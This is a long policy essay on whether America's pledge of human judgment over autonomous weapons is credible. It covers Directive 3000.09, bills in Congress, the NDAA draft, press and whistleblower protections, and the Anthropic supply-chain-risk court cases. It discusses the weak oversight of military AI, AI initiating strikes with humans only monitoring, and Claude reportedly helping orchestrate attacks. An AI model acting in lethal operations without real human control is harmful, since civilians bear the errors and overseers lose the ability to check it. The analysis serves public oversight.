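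One week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by June 26. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians in countries that host American bases. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. Gallego based his case on the safety of American troops and access to foreign bases, and did not mention a promise to a rival. Neither concern would arise if a weapon violated the rule but hit only the enemy.

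Gallego had not heard back about a week later, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A single minority senator can ask questions but cannot issue a subpoena. The Pentagon did give NOTUS a statement, in which an unnamed official said that department policies ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that under Directive 3000.09 an operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities.

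The directive contains no such rule, since it permits weapons that select their own targets. The official's version is the stronger promise, but a rival's analyst who compares the two has to ask which one the military follows. "Critical operational decisions" is also no more precise than the directive's "appropriate levels".

In January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the last revision, briefed reporters before its release and called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). This time the deadline passed, and by early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published or announced a new text. The update may simply be late. If the department has issued one without releasing it, the defense committees are the only ones the 2024 act requires it to inform. A rival would then keep planning around the 2023 text after it had stopped applying. That would be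 worse for the rival than a published revision that weakened the rule, because it could adjust to a published one.

### What the June bills would require

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in late spring. The sponsors included Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the defense appropriations subcommittee, introduced another bill on June 8.

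Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would go further than the directive. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritize or engage targets. For each engagement or class of engagements, the military would have to name an accountable commander who exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force, however much of the work the AI had done.

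Under the bill's definition, the responsible officer is the highest-ranking one in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Congress and the courts would know whom to hold responsible, but a senior officer who answers for a whole class of engagements may not have seen any of them. The bill would also require the military to record the target-selection data, the decision logic and the human operators' actions in enough detail for someone to review compliance afterwards. These records might show that an officer had approved eighty recommendations at three seconds each, which Congress would not learn under any rule now in force.

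The bill would also restore a safeguard that the Pentagon removed in 2023. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications link could not attack targets that no authorized operator had selected. The 2012 directive applied this rule only to semi-autonomous weapons, and Schiff's bill would extend it to autonomous ones. Militaries want autonomy partly because enemies jam communications, so this clause would constrain them more than most of the others.

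Another clause would require the defense secretary to publish any change to the department's ethical principles for AI, or to its 2022 plan for carrying them out, at least 30 days before the change took effect. This notice would directly help foreign readers, but the bill does not extend it to Directive 3000.09, where a rival would most want it.

### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. Its sections on autonomous weapons mostly follow the Reed–Coons bill, and the Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement for the first time, along with the directive's review process. It also lists features that the weapons must have:

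- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and shut it down.
- A fail-safe must let them take manual control.
- The weapon must give them adequate monitoring data.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection.

The committee would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. NOTUS also reports that the draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, which would extend the pledge from weapons to some software that advises commanders. Such software is already in use. Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

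The Arms Control Association sees the list of features as an attempt to spell out a phrase that has never had a clear definition. NOTUS objects that the draft doesn't say what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair because the list covers the weapon, not its operator's conduct. A weapon could have a display, a fail-safe and a complete log while its operator approved everything without reading it. The records of target selection would help an investigator reconstruct what the weapon did, but as the Arms Control Association describes them, they don't have to cover what the operator did, whereas Schiff's would.

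The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban would write the American commitment in the Lima statement into law, so a later president could not abandon it simply by not repeating it. Like the Lima sentence, it would still allow the use of AI to shape the advice on which the president acts. Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out.

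The main argument against putting so much into law is that the military needs flexibility. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be outdated within six months, and that American rules must take account of what adversaries bring to the battlefield. Horowitz told NOTUS that officials wrote the 2023 directive to adapt to new technology. He was less worried than the Democrats about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force. Their positions are compatible if the law fixes the principle and leaves technical detail to the Pentagon. The promise to rivals would then be durable, but its practical meaning could still change every year.

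The committee's draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI and would create a military command for them, so the committee was not trying to slow the technology down. Leaders of both parties on the committee were willing to write the human-judgment rule into the same bill, though an analyst in Beijing might read the rule as a concession made to win Democratic support for a large expansion. If an opposition party's endorsement is evidence that a commitment will last, their joint support is better evidence than any single administration's directive.

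### An unfinished law and a new majority

The committee approved the whole NDAA by 18 votes to 9, but the bill then stalled. On July 14 the full Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to a mid-November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout* (2026). At the time of the briefing, committee staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise.

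Negotiators were apparently still trying to finish the text later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified the size of the defense budget and possible new military action against Iran as the hardest disputes. Human judgment over weapons was not among them, which might help the clauses survive or make them easy to trade away. Both versions expire if Congress does not enact a final bill by January 3, 2027.

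On that day Democrats take control of both chambers. They won at least 255 House seats in the November elections, and with allied independents they will hold at least 55 Senate seats. Reed is in line to chair the committee that adopted most of his bill, so the human-judgment clauses would have a powerful sponsor if work on them had to start again. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee.

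A majority of 55 is still five short of the 60 votes the Senate usually needs to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override him. Both parties want the yearly NDAA to pass, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 act. A clause on human judgment therefore has a better chance in the NDAA than as a separate law.

The new majority will also gain influence over the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo in which the project's leaders said they intend to consult Congress by December 31 about the powers the command needs. They wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent writes that a new unified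 command requires authorization in law. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation.

Either way, the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. The Pentagon plans to send its choice to Trump by January 7, so the nomination will probably go to the new Senate. Senators could publicly ask the nominee what human judgment requires when one operator supervises fifty drones, and whether he would report crews that had stopped exercising it. His answers would not bind the department, but they would give later hearings a clearer standard than "appropriate".

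### What Congress can see

The Pentagon writes the notices and reports that Congress has demanded. To check whether they are complete, committees have traditionally relied on informal contact with officers, engineers and program staff. In late 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered staff to get approval from the department's legislative affairs office before sharing information with Congress, according to AlterNet's *Trump's Pentagon chief abruptly announces new policy to stiff-arm Congress*, which drew on reporting by Breaking Defense and Axios. The rule covers requests for technical help as well as formal letters.

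The order applies to people acting in their official capacity, so it does not forbid an officer from approaching a legislator as a private citizen. But it told the legislative affairs office to collect contact lists and track past dealings with Congress. An engineer who once explained a targeting system to committee staff might reasonably worry about being on such a list. One House committee member objected that "Congress decides who Congress will talk to". Congress can still summon witnesses, but it must first know whom to summon and what to ask.

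The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, could give committees another source of information. The Senate draft would expand its job to include ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the administration's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. Congress has not agreed to that cut, and a stopgap law continues 2026 funding levels until December 11. Even a well-funded office would mostly learn whether the weapon works. It could observe how crews use a system during a test, but operators who know they are being watched are likely to be more attentive than on an ordinary night shift.

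The October report by the Government Accountability Office shows what Congress can learn through its own auditors. According to KJZZ, besides raising doubts about monitoring, the auditors found that the Pentagon division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The auditors could find this because staffing is easy to count, but their survey of officials who build AI systems cannot show how crews behave once the weapons are in service.

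Small differences in what Congress can see could change a leader's decision. In the last version of the worked example, Congress had a 0.2 chance of discovering a secret breach and the press had a 0.35 chance, for a combined chance of 0.48. A leader who gained 10 from cheating and lost 20 if exposed would therefore cheat. If better records raised Congress's chance to 0.24, the combined chance would rise to about 0.51 and she would keep her promise. If restrictions on contact halved Congress's chance to 0.1, the combined chance would fall to about 0.42. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule about who may answer a committee's questions can matter as much to a rival as the wording of the directive.

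### How the record does on the four tests

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it expose a hidden breach? | Would it make the pledge harder to drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to the directive | In force | No, only a revision | No |
| Yearly report on autonomous weapons | In force | Rarely, since officials report what they approved or waived | No |
| Notice of waivers | In force | Only if officials recorded a waiver | No |
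| Nuclear safeguards statement | In force | No | Slightly |
| Senate committee's human-judgment clauses | Awaiting a final NDAA | Sometimes, if someone audits the records | Yes |
| Senate committee's nuclear-launch ban | Awaiting a final NDAA | No | Yes |
| Schiff's bill | In committee | More often, because it covers operators' actions | Yes |

Congress has done best at learning of open revisions and waivers, which the Pentagon itself puts in writing. It has done little to make hidden breaches easier to notice. The proposals that would help most depend on crews keeping honest records and auditors reading them.

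Punishment is also weak, since the waiver law provides no penalty for a late or missing notice. Congress can withhold money or refuse to confirm nominees, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found many clauses in the Senate bill that restrict officials' travel until they meet Congress's demands. A travel ban inconveniences an undersecretary but hardly offsets a military advantage. A funding cut could, if both chambers passed it and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto.

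The pledge is still as easy to change as it was in 2012. The committee's clauses would fix that more completely than any other current proposal. Until they pass, a rival has to treat the pledge's central sentence as a policy that one official can rewrite and that the president has ordered the department to reopen every year.

A rival judges American promises of restraint partly from the public record. The statutes, bills and votes show that legislators in both parties want a human-judgment rule. But the record also shows that a senator waited for answers, that the deadline for a new directive passed without a published text, and that officials planned for a new command even if Congress did not act. The events of 2026 give more reason to doubt than to believe that Congress can hold the Pentagon to its word. Oversight by the new majority could change that during 2027.

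### Waived programs and war powers

If the Pentagon placed an autonomous weapon inside a waived special access program, most legislators might not receive any of the notices required by law. Patell and Guest list these programs and the president's war powers among the institutions the United States could redesign to demonstrate restraint without waiting for a technical breakthrough.

Reforming waived programs would mainly make exposure more likely. Congress could, for example, bar the secretary from using the waiver for any weapon that selects its own targets, so that whole committees and their cleared staff would learn of it. They would still have to keep the secret, but more people could compare the program with the public pledge, consult lawyers and object together, which members who received limited briefings on surveillance could not do. A rival would benefit from being able to read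 the prohibition itself, though it would never see the reports.

Once Congress finds out, its options depend partly on the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. Autonomous weapons make that law easier to avoid. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, were not "hostilities" under the law, partly because American troops faced little risk. That argument would be even stronger for a war fought by machines. Congress could prevent this by defining hostilities to include attacks by uncrewed weapons, or by requiring its consent before the military delegated the conduct of a campaign to AI. It would also need a way to stop the operation, since the president would probably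 veto a resolution to end it.

The two reforms would have more effect together than separately, as a last version of the worked example shows. Each insider again has a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing the breach in any year, and the leader expects to serve eight years. She gains 10 by cheating and loses 20 if exposed. Wider briefings raise the number of insiders from 20 to 70.

| | 20 insiders | 70 insiders |
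|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure in eight years | 15% | 43% |
| Exposure brings punishment only (the pledge needs a chance above 50%) | Breaks the pledge | Breaks the pledge |
| Exposure also stops the program before it yields any gain (the pledge needs a chance above 33%) | Breaks the pledge | Keeps the pledge |

Wider briefings alone would still leave exposure too unlikely to deter her, and stronger war powers alone would let Congress stop a program it would probably never hear of. The example favors the reforms by assuming that cleared legislators are as likely to reveal a secret as anyone else, and that Congress would act before the weapons had given the military any advantage, which it probably would not do in a three-week war.

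## Courts, journalists and insiders as checks on the American rule

Most of what Congress knows about the military's use of AI comes from the Pentagon's reports on itself. In the earlier scandals, insiders and journalists usually revealed what such reports left out, and judges sometimes ruled on it afterwards. Some evidence of how these checks work on a human-judgment pledge came in 2026, when a news agency described an unreleased military manual on targeting and two courts ruled in a dispute over a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons.

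### An unannounced targeting manual

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to fire at, without telling the public. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and reported on it in June, in a story that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

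If an officer has to initiate a strike, doing nothing prevents it, but if the officer only monitors, the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it.

The paper also says that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the manual does not supply. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

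A Pentagon official repeated to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and said the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The same day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents for commanders and promised to keep human judgment at the center of every targeting decision. These statements don't strictly contradict the manual, since the officials were describing the present and the manual describes the future. But the official's claim about targets is true only if AI is defined narrowly, because the Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator's command since the 1980s.

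The manual did not breach Directive 3000.09, which already permits weapons that choose their own targets once senior officials approve them. It may not have changed any rule. In November 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), which sets out how officers write doctrine, introduced a "futures chapter", and the passage on AI looks like an early example of one. If so, the passage is a forecast, and a commander could not cite it as permission. But the document that contains it has real authority. The preface to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the last edition open to the public, describes doctrine as governing what the armed forces do in joint operations.

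This is best described as an unannounced revision of the military's expectations. It was lawful, but a rival relying on published texts had no notice of it until June. The previous update, from September 2024, was not public either, so the practice of withholding updates may predate the present administration.

Bloomberg's report came about two months after the approval, while the fastest of the earlier disclosures took four years. This was a success for the press, and it gave rivals the notice that an announcement would have given them in April. But it is weak evidence about whether hidden breaches would come out, because the manual was unclassified and many people had reason to read it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reported that the service had updated its own targeting doctrine to match the joint one, including 50 revised definitions. Earlier targeting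 manuals have also become public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 230-page manual from 2016 that the Pentagon had marked for official use only.

A reporter who wants such a manual needs one source willing to share a file, but to learn that an air-defense crew left its weapon in autonomous mode overnight, she would need a source from that crew or someone who had seen its logs. The Bloomberg story therefore gives an analyst who had put the yearly chance of exposing a hidden breach at 2 to 4 percent little reason to raise that figure.

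Accidents attract scrutiny that accurate strikes do not, even when the officer who approved an accurate strike never checked the target. A few weeks before it approved the new doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation of a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

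### Press access and leak investigations

The Pentagon has made this kind of reporting harder. Under rules it imposed in October 2025, officials could treat reporters who solicited unapproved information from department staff as security risks and revoke their building passes. The rules also covered unclassified material like the targeting manual. Nearly all the large American news organizations rejected the terms and handed in their passes. The New York Times sued that December, and the litigation continued into 2026.

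Reporters without passes can still phone people, meet them elsewhere and receive documents, but they lose the casual corridor conversations through which they learn which documents to ask about. Sources also have more to explain if a security officer finds a reporter's number on their phones.

On July 13, 2026, a few weeks after the targeting story, Hegseth announced a joint task force to identify and prosecute "leakers" of sensitive information, according to a photo caption in Navy Times' *Pentagon expands firearm access for off-duty military members on base*. "Sensitive" is broader than "classified" and might cover an unreleased manual. Prosecutors would have trouble bringing a serious charge over an unclassified document, but the department can dismiss or reassign an employee without a criminal charge.

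Insiders who disclose classified information risk prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime to give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. Courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about American drone strikes, some of which indicated that most of the people killed in one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. Reporters also face pressure. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson of The Washington Post while investigating a contractor whom prosecutors accused of keeping classified documents.

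Internal documents still reach journalists. In December 2026, almost five months after Hegseth announced the task force, Vincent published the internal memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. But that memo sets deadlines for building an organization its leaders want to promote, so whoever shared it may have had little to fear. The task force is more likely to silence someone who knows something embarrassing about a classified weapon.

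### Why judges seldom reach the question

A court can examine the Pentagon's conduct only if somebody sues, and American judges have developed several doctrines that keep national security disputes out of court.

A plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged the 2008 surveillance law. They spoke regularly with foreigners whom the government was likely to monitor, and some had paid for flights to avoid using the telephone. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because they could not show that the government had intercepted any of their calls, and the program's secrecy gave them no way to do so.

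The outcome changed after Snowden broke the law by leaking documents. One was an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' calling records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so the leaked order gave it the standing it could not otherwise have shown. In 2015 it won the appeals court ruling against bulk collection.

An American who objects to autonomous weapons could not sue over a decision to delegate targeting to AI, because she has no injury distinct from anyone else's. A foreigner whose house an American missile destroyed does have such an injury, but he would have to show that AI chose the house, and only the people he is suing could tell him whether it did.

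Even a plaintiff with a clear injury may lose under the political-question doctrine, by which courts leave some matters to the elected branches. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Their family asked a court to declare the strike unlawful. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, holding that judges may not second-guess the executive's choice of a military target. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a separate one in which she called congressional oversight a joke and doubted that the executive would police itself.

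Either the government or a plaintiff could try to distinguish the choice of a target from the rule about who chooses it. A court might find it easier to decide whether a required review took place than whether a strike was wise. No court has tested this distinction in a case about an autonomous weapon.

If a case survived that far, the state secrets privilege would probably end it. The privilege lets the government withhold evidence when there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. Its modern form dates from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without any judge reading the report. When the families obtained it about half a century later, they found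 evidence of poor maintenance and, they argued, no secrets worth protecting. In a lawsuit over delegation to AI, the central evidence would be the weapon's operating mode and the log of approvals, both plainly military secrets.

A judge would also have little law to apply. The directive is an internal policy, and the 2023 declaration and the Lima sentence are not legally binding, so a foreign government would have no right to enforce any of them. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence, excludes claims arising from wartime combat or in a foreign country. American troops hit by their own side's weapon could not sue under it either, because since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred service members from using the act to sue for injuries connected with their service. The Senate committee's clauses would turn the promise into law but would not by themselves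 let anyone sue over it.

### The Anthropic cases

A dispute about autonomous weapons reached two federal courts in 2026 because the company involved had lost business, which courts recognize as an injury. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied American defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its usage policy for the military barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

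In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On January 9 Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

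The department's worry was reasonable, because a military cannot easily plan a war around software whose supplier may object to how it is used. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Amodei accepted publicly that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

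On February 24 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal paperwork followed on March 3. On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in California and one in Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes.

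Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company due process. She also held that the company did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close". She wrote that the department was free to choose another AI vendor but not to impose such broad penalties.

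On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the separate designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority reasoned that a company manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic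 asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

| | District court, California (August 27) | D.C. Circuit (September 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
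| Does Anthropic fit? | No | Yes |
| Free speech and due process claims | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Must a person decide to use force? | Not decided | Not decided |

The rulings concern speech, procedure and procurement. Neither court decided whether a human must approve a strike or whether the military may use Claude in an autonomous weapon, and neither ruling implies any particular view of Directive 3000.09.

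The court rulings still affect the pledge indirectly. A supplier's refusal might have been a second safeguard, since a military that broke its own rule would also have had to break a contract. Hegseth's January order removes that safeguard from future contracts, and under the D.C. Circuit's decision a company can lose military work for training a refusal into its model. Lin's ruling offers some protection to a company that only expresses its views.

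In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, unwilling to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped to justify the department's caution, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Deeks had predicted that the opacity of AI would add to judges' usual deference on national security. Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep people in control, but the two judges suggested it was a reason to defer to the officials who had refused to promise the company that control.

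A foreign analyst could still learn from the case. The judge's order quotes private emails, describes a closed meeting with the defense secretary, and establishes that the Pentagon refused to accept a contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The refusal is consistent with the directive, which has never banned such warfare. It could also reflect a dislike of letting suppliers set military rules, and Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable". An analyst who thought the American pledge meant that no machine would ever choose a target would have to correct that reading.

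### What protects an insider

Someone in an operations room who sees approvals become automatic has several lawful ways to report it, and which one applies depends on their employer.

| Insider | Main protection | Who may receive a classified report |
|---|---|---|
| Service member | Military Whistleblower Protection Act | Inspectors general, cleared members of Congress |
| Civilian Pentagon employee | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | Inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel, in some cases Congress |
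| Intelligence employee or contractor | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees |
| Employee of another defense contractor | A separate law on contractor reprisals | Inspectors general, Congress and contract officials, if cleared |

These laws do not protect a person who gives classified information to a newspaper, and they do not provide for sharing it with a foreign government. A rival benefits from them only if an inspector or a committee later publishes something.

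Under the 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If not, the employee may approach the committees directly, following the agency's instructions for doing so securely.

In 2019 an intelligence officer used this law to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress obtained it only after the inspector general told the committees that it existed. An officer who reported that an air-defense crew had stopped checking its targets could meet the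 same objection, since air defense is not intelligence work. The military's whistleblower law would suit that officer better because it protects reports to any member of Congress or inspector general, but it sets no deadline for passing the report on.

Whichever law applies, it covers only certain kinds of reports, usually of a violation of a law, rule or regulation, or of a serious abuse or danger. A report that a unit had skipped the senior review of an autonomous weapon would qualify, but a report that an officer had approved eighty targets without reading them might not, because an investigator would have to decide whether the officer's judgment had been "appropriate". That vague wording makes it harder for voters to hold a minister to account, and it also leaves a whistleblower unsure whether he is legally protected.

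Employers can also retaliate by revoking a security clearance, which ends most careers in this field. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 law forbade agencies to revoke clearances as reprisals, but the executive branch handles the appeals.

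Some of the people who would receive these reports have lost their posts. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others in January 2025. That September, Hegseth told senior officers that he was overhauling the inspector general's process and ending anonymous complaints. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that he also removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Military lawyers advise commanders on strikes and review new weapons, so they are among the people most likely to notice that human approval has become a formality. A rival's analyst would count their replacement as a reason to expect fewer objections from inside, though it does not prove that the new lawyers will stay quiet.

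In the worked example, the leader faced a 43 percent chance of exposure over eight years with 70 insiders. That was enough to deter her if exposure also stopped the program. If fear of prosecution made each insider half as likely to talk, the chance would fall to 24 percent, and she would break the pledge. A campaign against leakers could therefore cancel most of what Congress would gain by widening its briefings.

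### The people who build the software

Private companies now write much of the AI that the military uses, and their engineers swear no oath and often have no security clearance. These engineers first showed how they could act as witnesses in 2018, when Google employees learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video with AI. Several thousand signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

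The protest exposed a program that might otherwise have drawn little attention, but did not stop it. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge from its principles. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees over demonstrations against a contract with the Israeli government.

In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's competitors, filed court briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill debate among the people best placed to understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Their support is more persuasive because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But they wrote about the risks of AI in general and the effect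 on their profession, and none of them could report what a military unit had done with AI.

Anthropic's staff could not have told the court either, because they had no direct way to see whether the military obeyed the company's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in Lin's order, after delivering a model the company cannot see the military's prompts or alter or shut down the software. Google's engineers knew in 2018 what they were building, but the makers of a general-purpose model know less about how it will be used, because the same Claude can summarize a report or rank a list of targets.

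Supplier employees are therefore better witnesses to what the military asks for than to what it does. They attend negotiations, see draft terms and know which limits a customer wants removed. But asking about operations can cause trouble for their employer. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to another software vendor. The record does not show what the executive wanted to know, and Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection. An engineer at another supplier who read the memorandum would learn that a question about an operation might be held against her employer.

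According to the order, Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software cannot use them to block anything. If the government keeps them, an inspector general or a congressional committee could request them even if no insider came forward. The scores might show that a unit had begun asking the model which targets to strike, though an inspector would still have to find out whether anyone had evaluated the answers.

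## Other democracies and China

The checks on the American rule looked weak in 2026, but one administration's politics may have been the cause. Britain and Israel also have elected governments, opposition parties, independent courts and reporters who investigate the armed forces. If those institutions make promises of military restraint more credible, a rival should see some evidence of this in both countries and have more reason to doubt China's promises than theirs.

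### Britain's promise and its definitions

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy on military AI in June 2022. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets but, like the American directive, sets no minimum level of involvement. Within three months, a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would explain the phrase to officers who had to judge whether a particular weapon was acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). In November 2024, the ministry used a different phrase, "appropriate human oversight", in its internal rules on AI, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

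The ministry also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Since the ministry decides how much involvement is appropriate, it also decides which weapons its promise covers. According to Computer Weekly, the campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

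An older British definition made the promise even easier to keep because it covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Christian Enemark observed in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords inquiry that this seemed to apply only to highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. Britain already operates the automatic Phalanx gun, according to POST, Parliament's science research office.

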